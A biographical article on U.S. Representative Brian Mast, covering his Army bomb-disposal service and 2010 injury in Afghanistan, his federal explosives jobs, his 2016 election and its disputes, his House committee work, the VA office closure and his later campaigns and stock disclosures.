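# Brian Mast's career, from Army bomb technician to chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee

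## Army service and injury, 2000–2012

Brian Mast is a Republican politician and former Army bomb disposal technician who has represented a stretch of Florida's Atlantic coast in the U.S. House of Representatives since January 2017. Since January 2025 he has also chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles the law on export controls, the rules that limit which goods and technologies companies may sell abroad and to whom. He enlisted in the Army Reserve in 2000, moved to active duty in 2006 and lost both legs to a homemade bomb in Afghanistan in September 2010, when he was 30. According to the Biographical Directory of Congress, as reprinted by Voteview, he was in the Army until 2012 and then worked at the Department of Homeland Security as an explosives specialist until 2015. He won his House seat in November 2016 and has held it at every election since. The Associated Press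 projected his latest win on November 3, 2026, as Romano and Garcia (2026) reported in *Republican Brian Mast wins reelection in Florida's 21st Congressional District*. The win gave him a sixth term, as Breckenridge (2026) noted in *Brian Mast wins reelection in Florida’s 21st Congressional District*.

The House numbers its two-year terms. Mast took his seat in January 2017, at the start of the 115th Congress. The 119th began in January 2025, and the 120th begins in January 2027. Members do most of their detailed work on bills in committees, each with its own subject, and most committees divide that subject among subcommittees. The chair comes from the majority party, leads the committee and largely sets its agenda. The senior member from the minority party is called the ranking member. Mast's seat was Florida's 18th district until January 2023, when it became the 21st, with new boundaries.

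### What an EOD technician does on a night raid

Explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) is the military specialty of finding, identifying and disarming or destroying bombs and other munitions. In Afghanistan, these included improvised explosive devices (IEDs), homemade bombs that insurgents often buried and that a footstep could set off. Bartlinski and Gunn's *New Improvised Explosive Device Exhibit* sorts IEDs by what triggers them: the victim, a person giving a command, a timer or a suicide bomber. Victim-operated IEDs are the most dangerous to a soldier on foot in the dark, because a tripwire or pressure plate works without anyone watching it.

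Mast walked in front on raids as the EOD technician. In a 2018 talk printed in Career Education Review as *Mast*, he said the missions always took place in darkness and the men never turned on a light. He told Army Times in October 2015 that he searched the ground for tripwires, batteries, disturbed dirt or anything else that looked out of place. The soldiers behind him followed the lane he had checked. In the Washington Examiner's *Courage in facing the ‘unknown’* (2020), he described his role as disarming bombs or placing them.

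A bomb technician's work gets harder once a bomb has gone off. *Airborne EOD Soldier receives second highest medal* (Ham, 2015) describes a raid in October 2013 on which Staff Sergeant Jeffery Dawson was the only EOD technician, with nobody to take over if a bomb hit him. He had to clear a path for the medics to reach the wounded, then a path to safety for everyone else. Working for more than two hours in poor visibility, with two blast injuries of his own, he located three pressure-plate IEDs and six more suspected devices. *Explosive Ordnance Disposal first sergeant earns U.S. Special Operations Command award* (Ham, 2023) reports an award to First Sergeant Chad Staples, who cleared a path for 13 wounded people after an explosion had injured him too.

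### From the Reserve to the 28th Ordnance Company

Mast joined the Army Reserve in May 2000 as a combat engineer, a soldier who builds and clears obstacles for other troops. Harvard Extension School's *A Veteran Sets His Sights on Harvard, and Congress* says he enlisted straight out of high school, which is slightly imprecise, since the Biographical Directory dates his graduation to 1999. In 2006, according to Army Times, he moved to the active Army to become an explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) technician. A White House biography published with *My Guests at Tonight's State of the Union Address* (Biden, January 2011) gives roughly the same date but says he "joined the Special Forces". This is probably a mistake, because the Special Forces are a particular branch of the Army, and Mast's EOD unit supported special operations troops without belonging to that branch.

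The Army taught explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) in two phases. Soldiers took the first at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama until 2011, when the Army moved it to Fort Lee, Virginia. The second, more demanding phase was at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A soldier who changed specialty in 2006 would therefore have started at Redstone. *'Challenge' punctuates first EOD graduation at Fort Lee* (Bell, 2011) covered the first class to finish phase one in Virginia. Sergeant First Class Ronald Pearson, an instructor who had trained at Redstone, told Bell that he had seen nothing in the first phase of what would be expected of him at Eglin.

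The whole course took about nine months, at least in later years. The U.S. Army's *Explosive Ordnance Disposal (EOD) Specialist (89D)*, a recruiting page archived in 2012, lists 39 weeks of job training in addition to 10 weeks of basic training. The U.S. Army's *Future sustainers acquire robotics knowledge during phase 1 of EOD specialist course* (2021) describes a course with seven weeks in Virginia and seven months at Eglin. Students learned to identify munitions, work with robots and destroy dangerous ordnance with explosives.

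Mast was later selected for the 28th Ordnance Company. The Army activated the company at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in June 2008 to provide all EOD support for the 75th Ranger Regiment, the Army's premier raiding force, according to a U.S. Army article about one of the company's parachute jumps. Applicants must already be qualified EOD technicians. They submit a file and take mental and physical tests. Those who pass move to Fort Bragg for a course in direct action, the military's term for short raids and strikes. The company's commander described this process long after Mast's time, but Spencer (2012) had already mentioned a compulsory assessment and selection in *The EOD mission*.

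According to Bartlinski and Gunn, the unit has deployed 100 members since 2008, and they have carried out about 5,500 combat operations. Baker (2018) wrote in *28th EOD Soldiers Honored in Awards Ceremony* that the unit deploys more often than any other EOD company.

Ham (2023), in the Army article *Retired Special Forces operator led charge to create elite Army EOD*, gives 2011 as the year the 28th began, which would mean Mast could not have served in it in 2010. The 2008 date has better support, because the Army's article on the parachute jump gives the month and the order that came with it, and Bartlinski and Gunn also write that the company worked for special operations from 2008. Spencer dates the company's first parachute jump to November 10, 2011, so Ham was probably giving the year it became an airborne unit. By the time of that jump, Mast had been in hospital for more than a year.

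### The mission of September 19, 2010

According to the White House, Mast deployed to Afghanistan in July 2010. He worked with the regiment's 1st Battalion, whose rotation had begun on May 16. *Rangers receive awards for recent deployments* (Gould, 2011), an Army report, gives the battalion's totals up to December 17. The battalion carried out over 550 classified operations, more than two a day. It killed hundreds of people and captured more than 1,400, of whom commanders considered 229 "high value". It took 42 casualties, including seven Rangers killed in action.

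According to the Army's own account, Gould's report of January 2011, Mast was seriously injured while clearing a lane for the Rangers during the battalion's attack in the Arghandab District of Kandahar, a province in southern Afghanistan. Major Jason Davis, the battalion's personnel officer, added that Mast had by then saved numerous Rangers from injury or worse. Gould did not date the attack or describe the bomb or the wounds. The White House biography and an Army photograph caption, *EOD Wounded Warrior looks to future education and career* (Bush, 2011), both give the date as September 19.

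Nearly all the more specific details come from Mast's own interviews and writing from 2015 onward. In *My Alive Day*, Mast (2022) wrote that his team received intelligence on a high-value target that evening and had orders to capture or kill the person. According to Harvard Extension School's profile, the raid was part of Operation Dragon Strike, a campaign to retake ground in the southern provinces. The helicopters came under fire before they could land. After they landed, Mast led the assault force through the dark toward the target's compound.

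Near the compound, he reached a spot where, he told Army Times, he would have planted a bomb if he were a bomber living there. He halted the unit, searched, and found nothing. He then signaled to the snipers behind him that he was going ahead.

Mast does not remember all of what followed. He told Army Times that the soldiers were crossing a small waterway on a narrow bridging ladder when one of them fell. He said he was told that he had moved back to help pull the man out and, while doing so, stepped on the IED he had suspected was there. He said he remembered the step itself "pretty vividly".

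Mast's turn back toward the fallen soldier is the least certain part of the story. It rests on a single interview five years after the event, in which he relied on what unnamed people had told him. The Harvard profile and his 2022 essay both omit the ladder and the fall, and go almost directly from the search to the explosion. Gould describes him as clearing a lane. These accounts don't directly contradict each other, since Gould may have been describing Mast's task that night rather than his last few steps, and Mast may have shortened the story when retelling it. But the Army's report supports only the general account that Mast was clearing the way for Rangers during an attack when he was hurt.

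Mast has consistently described flying through the air after the blast, landing with dirt in his eyes or mouth, and hearing over his earpiece that "EOD" was hit, which meant him. Other soldiers tightened tourniquets on his legs and carried him to a helicopter, and the last thing he recalls is their salute. He woke on September 25 at Walter Reed Army Medical Center in Washington.

Accounts of Mast's injuries differ on how much of his legs he lost. The White House biography, the earliest account, says he lost both legs "just below the knee" and an index finger, and also lists a broken arm, shrapnel wounds and a damaged eardrum. Army Times and the Harvard profile say he lost his legs above the knee, and the Washington Examiner says at the knees. The White House version is very likely wrong, because the Harvard profile also describes Mast pointing to the mechanical knee in his prosthetic leg,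 which he would not need if he had kept his own knees.

### The award ceremony and the four medals

On January 21, 2011, about 80 Rangers of the 1st Battalion received medals at Hunter Army Airfield in Georgia. Mast, the second person recognized, stood up from his wheelchair to accept his award from the battalion's commander, Colonel Michael Foster, as an honorary member of the unit. Gould did not say which medal he received. It was probably a Bronze Star, an Army Commendation Medal with Valor or a Purple Heart, which were among the awards she listed for that day.

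Mast's official biography, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast*, credits him with four medals. The Washington Examiner and USA Warrior Stories' *Brian Mast* list the same four, while Army Times named two in 2015.

| Medal | What the military gives it for | Who credits Mast with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze Star Medal | Heroism or meritorious service in a combat zone | Army Times, House Foreign Affairs Committee, Washington Examiner, USA Warrior Stories |
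| Purple Heart | Wounds from enemy action | Army Times, House Foreign Affairs Committee, Washington Examiner, USA Warrior Stories |
| Army Commendation Medal for Valor | Valor in combat | House Foreign Affairs Committee, Washington Examiner, USA Warrior Stories |
| Defense Meritorious Service Medal | Meritorious non-combat service in a joint assignment | House Foreign Affairs Committee, Washington Examiner, USA Warrior Stories |

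The three sources with the full list name the medals in the same order and in almost the same words. This suggests that they all come from a biography from Mast's office, so they should not count as three separate confirmations. Nothing in Gould's report conflicts with the list.

### His home post and his date of retirement

Gould called Mast a "Fort Stewart" EOD technician, but the 28th Ordnance Company was based at Fort Bragg from 2008. Fort Stewart is in Georgia, not far from the airfield where the ceremony took place. There is little doubt that Mast served in the 28th, as both Army Times and an Army caption in DVIDS's *Army EOD Team of the Year winners recognized by Congressional leaders* (2024) reported, but neither gave the date he joined. He may still have belonged on paper to a Fort Stewart unit in 2010, though this would not change what he was doing in Arghandab. Or Gould, who worked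 for the airfield's public affairs office, may simply have named the nearest large post.

Mast left Walter Reed on February 1, 2012, and retired from the Army that June as a staff sergeant. Army Times reported that he retired for medical reasons after 12 years of service. Some online biographies give 2011 as the end of his service, but the 2012 date fits an enlistment in May 2000 and the "more than 12 years" in his official biography, while a departure in 2011 would leave him short of 12. The Biographical Directory also ends his Army service in 2012. According to his official biography, he was still on active duty when he assisted two federal agencies during his recovery, and the directory dates his work for one of them to 2011 and 2012.

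## Federal explosives work and the 2016 election

During his recovery, Mast helped the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The NNSA is the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The ATF enforces federal law on guns and explosives and investigates bombings. After retiring from the Army, Mast took a third federal job, at the Department of Homeland Security.

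### Three agencies, 2011–2015

The Biographical Directory's entry, as reprinted by Voteview, lists Mast as an analyst at the National Nuclear Security Administration in 2011 and 2012. According to a campaign-era profile, he advised on explosives and counterterrorism in the agency's Office of Emergency Operations from July 2011 to February 2012. The end date fits his departure from Walter Reed that month.

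The directory lists him as an ATF instructor but gives no dates. Army Times reported that he helped teach a class about homemade explosives during his stay at Walter Reed, so he taught it sometime between September 2010 and February 2012. It is unclear how many classes he taught, or to whom.

Mast did his NNSA and ATF work before he retired from the Army. He was still on active duty at the time, according to both the Washington Examiner and the House Foreign Affairs Committee biography. Some biographies list this work alongside his later job, as if all three were civilian posts. The directory's entry can give the same impression because it places the NNSA and ATF work after his Army service without noting the overlap.

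Mast worked for Homeland Security as an explosive specialist from 2012 to 2015, but neither the directory nor his official biography names the part of the department that employed him. The department includes airport screeners, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard, so his job title doesn't show what he did day to day. The biography describes the work only as counterterrorism and national defense.

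Army Times, however, reported in 2015 that Mast had "interned" with Homeland Security while he was at Walter Reed, and did not mention a later job with the department. Probably both accounts are true and the internship led to the job, though the reporter may have mistakenly placed the later work during Mast's time at Walter Reed. The job must have ended by the time Mast entered the House race in June 2015, because federal law bars most government employees from running in partisan elections.

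### Harvard and the Israeli army base

Mast received a Bachelor of Liberal Arts degree in 2016 from Harvard Extension School, the university's division for adult and mostly part-time students. He concentrated in economics, with minors in government and environmental studies. He had earlier studied at Palm Beach Atlantic University from 2000 to 2002 and American Military University from 2008 to 2010, but the directory lists no degree from either.

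Mast's Harvard studies must have overlapped with his work at Homeland Security, although his official biography and the Washington Examiner both put Harvard afterward. According to Army Times, he began the degree after settling in Florida, taking intensive summer classes, and was already a Harvard student when he decided to volunteer in Israel in January 2015.

Mast told Army Times that he made that decision after seeing protests against Israel around Boston. As one protest broke up, he said, some of the protesters turned on him as an American serviceman. He went to a base outside Tel Aviv, where he packed medical kits and moved supplies for the Israeli military. He said that nobody should imagine him "carrying an Uzi through Gaza" and that he "was doing logistics work".

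Army Times wrongly named the program as Operation Protective Edge, which was Israel's name for its war in Gaza in July and August 2014. The fighting had been over for months when Mast arrived. Other accounts name Sar-El, an Israeli organization that places civilian volunteers in support jobs on military bases, and this matches the work he described. The statement in his official biography that he "volunteered to serve alongside the Israel Defense Forces" is accurate but could make readers think he had enlisted.

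### An open seat and a six-way primary

Florida's 18th district then covered St. Lucie and Martin counties and part of Palm Beach County. Patrick Murphy, a Democrat, took it from Republican Allen West by 1,904 votes in 2012 and held it with almost 60% of the vote in 2014. He gave it up to run for the Senate in 2016. According to Ballotpedia's *Florida's 18th Congressional District election, 2016*, his departure made it one of three battleground House seats in Florida.

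Mast, who had never held office, announced his candidacy on June 8, 2015, the same day as Rick Kozell, an attorney. He told Army Times that he had first thought of running while in his hospital bed. By October he had reported raising $170,000 in the latest quarter and said he had "pretty much doubled" his opponents' fundraising. ProPublica's *Brian Mast for Congress YEAR-END Filings* shows that he raised another $174,413 in the last quarter and ended the year with $211,532 in the bank.

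National Republicans did not pick a favorite early on. The National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), the party's campaign arm for House races, put five of the six eventual candidates on its list of promising challengers, leaving out only Mark Freeman. Ryan Zinke, a congressman and former Navy SEAL, endorsed Mast in October 2015. Tom Rooney, a Florida congressman, backed Rebecca Negron.

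The primary was on August 30, 2016, and only registered Republicans could vote. The vote counts below are from the Florida Division of Elections, as Ballotpedia reproduces them. The campaign finance figures are from ProPublica's *Florida’s 18th District House Race*, which draws on campaigns' financial filings with the Federal Election Commission.

| Republican candidate | Votes | Share | Raised, 2016 cycle |
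|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Mast | 24,099 | 38.0% | $2,967,557 (includes the general election) |
| Rebecca Negron | 16,242 | 25.6% | $1,127,782 |
| Mark Freeman | 10,000 | 15.8% | $1,901,728 |
| Carl Domino | 7,942 | 12.5% | $587,526 |
| Rick Kozell | 4,334 | 6.8% | $656,797 |
| Noelle Nikpour | 835 | 1.3% | $231,827 |

Mast won the Republican primary comfortably, by 7,857 votes, and his 38% was enough because Florida has no runoff. Spending did not decide the order of finish, since Freeman spent about $190 per vote and came third. By August 10, Mast was running low on money, with $174,486 left after a reporting period in which he spent much more than he raised, according to ProPublica's *Brian Mast for Congress PRE-PRIMARY Filings*.

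His support was also fairly even across the district. Palm Beach County's results page, *2016 Primary Election*, shows him with 36% of the vote there, which means he won about 39% in the other two counties combined. Negron fell to third in Palm Beach County, behind Domino, a former state representative.

Outside groups spent about $963,000 before the primary, with Conservative Congress Now! accounting for more than two-thirds of it. ProPublica's totals combine spending for and against candidates, so they do not show how much of this helped Mast.

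### The general election against Randy Perkins

On the same day, Randy Perkins won the Democratic primary with 60.4% of the vote. Perkins, a multimillionaire, ran the disaster recovery company AshBritt. He told Politico in May 2016 that he would pay for the rest of his campaign himself, calling the usual fundraising "disgusting and appalling". He also offered refunds to anyone who had already donated.

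The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC) supported Perkins but had doubts about him. Roll Call's *Leaked DCCC Memo Offers Window into Committee’s Candidate Research* describes an internal memo from April 2016 that hackers later stole and published. The committee liked Perkins's rags-to-riches story, but the memo listed accusations about AshBritt's work and billing, his past donations to Republicans and his campaign's "sometimes erratic decisions". It also singled out Mast. If he became the nominee, the committee expected character attacks on Perkins and a lot of outside spending.

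In August, the NRCC ran an ad that called Perkins "Rip-off Randy" and said even Democratic bosses questioned his character. The ad drew on the stolen memo, according to Roll Call's *Mueller report is a reminder that Russian hack hit House races, too*, and Democrats objected to the use of hacked material. The Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with House Republican leaders, made five ads in the race. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. The group's last ad, which Florida Politics covered on November 1, accused Perkins of overcharging a school district.

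Perkins had said he would not spend more than $5 million of his own money, according to the memo. His campaign spent $10,862,988, most of which must have been his, since he had stopped raising money in May. Mast's campaign spent $2,872,939 over the whole cycle, so Perkins's campaign outspent Mast's almost four to one.

Outside money largely closed that gap. The NRCC reported spending $3,273,229 on the general election, and the Congressional Leadership Fund reported $3,253,855. Including Mast's own spending, Republicans spent about $9.4 million. ProPublica lists no comparable spending by the DCCC, so the Democratic effort relied almost entirely on its candidate's fortune.

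Just before the vote, two of the three main ratings services called the race a toss-up, and the third, the Cook Political Report, rated it as leaning Republican. The only poll Ballotpedia lists, conducted in October by the Republican firm McLaughlin & Associates, had Mast ahead 47% to 40% among 400 people.

Mast won on November 8 by more than that poll suggested:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
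| Brian Mast (Republican) | 201,488 | 53.6% |
| Randy Perkins (Democrat) | 161,918 | 43.1% |
| Carla Spalding (independent) | 12,503 | 3.3% |
| Write-in | 9 | 0.0% |

These are the state's final figures. News reports from election night give Mast about 18,000 fewer votes, because counting had not finished.

TCPalm, the local newspaper site, credited Mast's win to his military story in the headline of its election-night analysis. This view has some merit. Democrats had worried about his record as a wounded veteran months before he was nominated, and he had built his campaign on it. He told Army Times that voters on the trail often said people who ask to lead should first ask to serve. The NRCC titled one of its ads for him "Service Over Self".

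But Mast's biography was only one of several advantages. Republicans had only narrowly lost the district in 2012, and they spent millions attacking Perkins's business record. The candidates differed less on local issues; Mast put the polluted Indian River Lagoon at the top of his platform, and Perkins ran an ad about it too. A Republican without Mast's story might also have won, though perhaps not by ten points.

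### World Patent Marketing

Two disputes about the campaign arose in Mast's first months in office. On March 16, 2017, Politico reported that he had links to World Patent Marketing, a Florida company that charged inventors to promote their ideas. The Federal Trade Commission was accusing the company and its owner of defrauding clients of millions of dollars. Florida Politics, summarizing the story that day, wrote that the company had appointed Mast to its advisory board.

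The company had announced the appointment in a press release and had given money to Mast's campaign. Mast replied that he knew nothing of any position on the board and had met people from the company only a couple of times. That June, the Florida Democratic Party filed a public records request for the emails Mast had given the FTC about the matter. Roen (2017) reported the request and wrote that the donation was $5,000 and came from the company's founder, Scott Cooper.

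The donation and the announcement connect Mast to the company, but neither shows that he did anything for it. None of these reports accuses Mast of taking part in the alleged fraud.

### The hacked voter data

The second dispute began on May 25, 2017, with a Wall Street Journal report about Aaron Nevins, a Republican consultant in Florida. Nevins had asked Guccifer 2.0, an online persona that Russian agents used to distribute stolen Democratic files, to send him some. According to The Hill's *GOP operative confirms receiving hacked data during campaign*, he received 2.5 gigabytes of DCCC documents and published some on his blog under a pseudonym. The documents included estimates of how many dependable and undecided Democratic voters lived in key districts, which would help a campaign decide where to send mail.

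The Journal first reported that Anthony Bustamante, a consultant to Mast's campaign, had used the data to buy more television advertising and cut back on mailers. Talking Points Memo's *Florida GOPer Helped Russian Hacker Disseminate Dems’ Voter Turnout Data* explains that the Journal then updated the story with a reply from Mast's spokesman, who said Bustamante had stopped working for the campaign in June 2016, months before the documents appeared. The Journal said it could no longer reach Bustamante.

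These two accounts are hard to reconcile. Nevins received the files in August 2016, according to Roll Call's summary of the Mueller report, the special counsel's account of Russian interference in the election. Talking Points Memo dates his request to September. With either date, a consultant who had left in June could not have used the files to run Mast's advertising. Either the spokesman had the departure date wrong or Bustamante's first account was wrong, and the updated story did not resolve which.

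Mast's reply is known mainly from his opponents' accounts. The DCCC's June 2017 press release, *Comey has “No Doubt” Russia stole materials used by Mast campaign*, quotes him as defending the use of "open source information". This sounds like a concession that the campaign had used the material, but the release gives only those three words and not the question he was answering. The DCCC also bought Facebook ads accusing Mast of lying about the data, but offered no evidence when it announced them.

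The Journal's story, as Talking Points Memo relayed it, covers only what Bustamante did. It does not establish that Mast knew about the data during the campaign or approved its use. According to Packet Storm's *Florida GOP Consultant Admits Working With Guccifer 2.0*, the Journal concluded that nobody could know whether the files had affected any of the Florida races.

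## Committee work in the House, 2017–2024

Mast entered the House in January 2017 with his party in the majority. On January 13 he received seats on the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, and he has kept both. He joined the Veterans' Affairs Committee in May 2018. The table draws on House rosters and committee announcements. Its list of subcommittees is complete only for the first two Congresses.

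| Congress | Committees | Subcommittees | Leadership posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2019) | Foreign Affairs; Transportation and Infrastructure; Veterans' Affairs (from May 2018) | Middle East and North Africa; Terrorism, Nonproliferation, and Trade; Water Resources and Environment; Coast Guard and Maritime Transportation; Economic Development, Public Buildings, and Emergency Management; Economic Opportunity; Health | Vice chairman, Water Resources and Environment (from January 2017); chairman, Coast Guard and Maritime Transportation (from September 2018) |
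| 116th (2019–2021) | Foreign Affairs; Transportation and Infrastructure | Asia, the Pacific, and Nonproliferation; Middle East, North Africa, and International Terrorism; Aviation; Coast Guard and Maritime Transportation; Water Resources and Environment | None |
| 117th (2021–2023) | Foreign Affairs; Transportation and Infrastructure | Europe, Energy, the Environment and Cyber | None |
| 118th (2023–2025) | Foreign Affairs; Transportation and Infrastructure | Oversight and Accountability | Chairman, Oversight and Accountability |

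Michael McCaul of Texas chaired the full Foreign Affairs Committee in the 118th Congress, and Mast succeeded him in the 119th, as Ballotpedia's *U.S. House Committee on Foreign Affairs* shows. Online biographies get some of Mast's committee posts wrong, for example by listing him as the full committee's chair in the 118th.

Another error is to list Mast as a current member of the Veterans' Affairs Committee. Sunshine State News' *Brian Mast Named to House Veterans Affairs Committee* (2018) dates his appointment to May 16, 2018. He was on the committee's roster in December 2018 but not in December 2020. He most likely left in January 2019, when Democrats took control of the House and the committee's Republican seats fell from 14 to 12. If so, he served on it for less than eight months.

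Mast first became a chairman in September 2018, when Bill Shuster, who chaired Transportation and Infrastructure, put him in charge of the Coast Guard subcommittee for the rest of the 115th Congress, less than four months. The subcommittee oversees the Coast Guard and the rules for ocean shipping. Mast had asked Shuster for the job, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Rep. Brian Mast Named Chairman of the Coast Guard and Maritime Transportation*. *Committees & Caucuses*, a page on Mast's website archived that December, still lists him as an ordinary member. His chairmanship ended when Republicans lost the House, though he stayed on the subcommittee.

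### Lake Okeechobee and the water bills

Mast gave water as his reason for wanting a seat on the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. His press release, reprinted by Capital Soup as *Mast Secures Spot on Transportation & Infrastructure, Foreign Affairs Committees* (2017), calls Florida's water infrastructure his "top priority" on the committee.

Lake Okeechobee lies inland from Mast's district, and the Army Corps of Engineers controls its level. When the lake gets too high for the dike around it, the Corps releases water through canals toward both coasts. The eastern canal feeds the St. Lucie River, which reaches the sea in the district. The releases bring too much fresh water into a salty estuary, along with fertilizer runoff and sometimes toxic algae. The Corps could avoid many of these releases by lowering the lake before the rainy season, but that would leave less water for farms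 and cities if a drought followed.

The Water Resources and Environment subcommittee oversees the Corps's water projects, so it was an obvious fit for a member with this problem. The committee made Mast the subcommittee's vice chairman on January 31, 2017, less than a month after he took office, according to AJOT's *Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Announces Subcommittee Rosters* (2017). Capital Soup (2017) reported that Shuster had recently joined him on a flight over the district's waterways. A vice chairman has little formal power beyond standing in for the chair, but the post gave Mast early standing on the issue.

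The committee's main vehicle for such projects is the Water Resources Development Act, which Congress usually passes every two years. Two of these acts mattered a great deal to the St. Lucie:

- The 2018 act authorized a large reservoir south of the lake. The reservoir would store water that the Corps would otherwise send to the coasts, and treatment marshes would clean it on its way to the Everglades. The act also told the Corps to speed up its review of the rules for the lake's level.
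- The 2020 act told the Corps to examine, as part of that review, what would happen if it stopped releasing water toward the St. Lucie altogether.

Both acts had many supporters in Florida's delegation, and it is hard to separate Mast's influence from theirs. The 2020 provision closely matched his district's interest, but it required a study and left the Corps free to release water.

Mast also worked on water policy outside these acts. His office's *Press Releases* lists three examples from May and June 2019. The House passed an estuaries bill he had worked on with Bill Posey, another Florida Republican. Mast introduced a bill that would require the Corps to prioritize public health. The Appropriations Committee raised funding for Everglades restoration to $200 million, "at Mast's urging".

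The credit given to Mast for project funding deserves some caution because it comes from his own office. His committee can authorize projects but not fund them, and he did not sit on Appropriations, so he had to lobby for the money like any other member.

### The office inside the veterans' hospital

In January 2018, Mast opened a constituent office inside the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical center in West Palm Beach. Members of Congress routinely help constituents resolve disputes with federal agencies, and Mast told Fox News that veterans' cases were his largest group. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the plan had taken more than a year to carry out and that David Shulkin, then the VA secretary, had helped. Mast had promised the office during his 2016 campaign, according to Vero News' *Congressman opens office in West Palm VA medical center*.

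The hospital was just inside the district of Alcee Hastings, a Democrat, and Mast said House rules barred him from holding office hours in another member's district. Hastings agreed to run the office jointly, and they brought in two more Democrats from the area, Lois Frankel and Ted Deutch. The members' staff took turns in Room 1A-366. Mast's staff were there on Mondays from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., Frankel's on Tuesdays at the same hours, and Deutch's once a month, according to *Our Offices*, an archived page from Mast's website.

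Mast called his office the first congressional office inside a VA facility. Federal News Network's *Florida Rep. Brian Mast opens office inside VA* called it the first inside any federal agency. His later press releases date the opening to 2017, probably because the permit began on November 1 of that year, two months before the office opened to veterans.

Mast then tried to write the arrangement into law. His Improving Veterans Access to Congressional Services Act would have required the VA to give members of Congress space in its facilities that was available during business hours and easy for constituents to reach (Capital Soup, 2018). The Veterans' Affairs Committee held a hearing on the bill that September, and Mast testified. Wounded Warrior Project, a large veterans' charity, endorsed the bill, according to Capital Soup (2018).

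A year later the VA ended the arrangement. The notice came from Richard Stone, the doctor then running the department's health system, in a letter whose date stamp appears to read August 30, 2019. Stone, in *Dr Stone Letter to Rep Mast*, gave these reasons:

- VA hospitals exist to treat veterans, and the department needed the space for care.
- The people using the office did not work for the VA or answer to its leaders.
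- No other federal hospital system had such an arrangement, and neither did any other part of the executive branch.
- The VA's lawyers had advised that the law did not authorize it.

Stone noted that only six of the 535 members of Congress had space in VA facilities. They were the four members at West Palm Beach and two Democrats, Darren Soto and Stephanie Murphy, who shared an office at the VA hospital in Orlando. All six had to leave by December 31, though the VA offered to help them arrange scheduled events on its property.

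Mast said the VA's real motive for closing his office in its medical center was to escape scrutiny. In *To Avoid Accountability, VA Evicts Veteran Congressman From Their Facility* (2019), published by his office, he argued that the closure would hurt veterans who could not easily travel to another office. He said the room was "the size of a storage closet" and that the office had met with more than 500 veterans, or about 25 a month. He told the local station WPTV, in *VA shuts down congressional office in medical center*, "I think they just don't want members of congress in there seeing things". Hastings and Deutch said they were "deeply disappointed".

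Mast had pressed the VA about security problems in June and about several deaths and other failures at the West Palm Beach hospital that year. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, though Audacy's *After grilling the VA, Florida congressman loses office space* connects his questioning to the loss of his office in its headline. The VA closed the Orlando office too, and if the date stamp reads August 30, the letter came before Mast testified for his bill in September.

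The VA's legal objection was stronger than its argument about space, since one small room would have added little to a hospital's capacity. An agency generally needs authority to let others use its property for free, and the only permit Stone cited expired in November 2018. Mast's bill would have supplied that authority, but Congress had not passed it.

The office stayed closed for more than five years. Mast demanded its return in August 2024, and the VA allowed it after Donald Trump became president again. According to The Floridian's *Mast Introduces Bill Improving Veterans' Access to Congressional Services*, the office reopened on April 8, 2025, and Mast reintroduced his bill. He announced in a newsletter, Stuart Martin Chamber's *Investing in our Veterans*, that his staff now worked there on Tuesdays and Thursdays.

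### The oversight subcommittee

After Republicans won back the House in 2022, Mast became chairman of the Foreign Affairs subcommittee on Oversight and Accountability in the 118th Congress. McCaul announced the new line-up in the committee's *Chairman McCaul Announces Subcommittee Membership for the 118th Congress*. Most of the other subcommittees cover a region of the world, while Mast's investigated how the State Department and other agencies, then run by a Democratic administration, did their work and spent their money.

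According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Committee Activity*, the subcommittee held a bipartisan roundtable on April 30, 2024, with relatives of Americans whom foreign governments or armed groups were holding. In May it announced a hearing titled "Money is Policy" on shortcomings in the State Department's foreign assistance. Foreign aid was a central issue for the full committee once Mast became its chair.

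That October, Mast also demanded answers from the Pentagon about its promotion of an official whom his congressional office accused of being an "Iranian influence agent". He made the demand through that office, so the accusation should not be treated as a subcommittee finding.

A subcommittee chair can choose subjects, call hearings and press officials for documents, but cannot change an agency's policy. In his two years as a subcommittee chair, Mast gained practice at questioning the State Department, which the full committee oversees.

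### Four re-elections and a new district number

Mast won four more terms between 2018 and 2024, with his two narrowest wins in the first two races.

| Year | District | Mast | Democratic opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18th | 54% | Lauren Baer, 46% |
| 2020 | 18th | 56.3% | Pam Keith, 41.5% |
| 2022 | 21st | 63.5% | Corinna Robinson, 36.5% |
| 2024 | 21st | 61.8% | Thomas Witkop, 38.2% |

In the 2018 Republican primary, Mast had to beat Mark Freeman, who had come third in the 2016 primary. Freeman called him an "establishment candidate" and objected mainly to his call for a ban on the sale of assault weapons, which Mast had made after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, that February.

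Jokes about rape and sex with underage girls, which Mast had posted online about a decade earlier, resurfaced during the 2020 race. The Washington Examiner reported that he apologized, calling them "disgusting and inappropriate".

Florida renumbered Mast's district when it redrew its map after the 2020 census, but the district still covers the same part of the coast. It became the 21st, the number previously held by Frankel's district farther south, which became the 22nd. Lists organized by district number therefore show Mast following Frankel, although he never ran against her.

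Mast's seven-point gain in 2022 probably had more to do with statewide voting than with his personal support or redistricting. Trump had won 54% within the new boundaries in 2020, close to Mast's share that year. Governor Ron DeSantis took 62% there in 2022, slightly less than Mast. The 2024 result is better evidence of personal support, since Mast ran almost four points ahead of Trump in the district.

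### Late stock disclosures

The STOCK Act of 2012 gives members of Congress at most 45 days to report most stock trades. Business Insider reported that Mast had missed the deadline three times:

- **Virgin Galactic:** He was late in disclosing a purchase of up to $100,000 in the space tourism company, made in the summer of 2021. According to the headline of the August 2021 article, he bought the shares days after one of its executives testified before his committee.
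- **Ideal Power:** He sold up to $50,000 of stock in February 2021 and reported it in August 2022.
- **Aphria:** In October 2022 he reported exchanging shares in this cannabis company for shares in another, Tilray, more than a year after the deadline.

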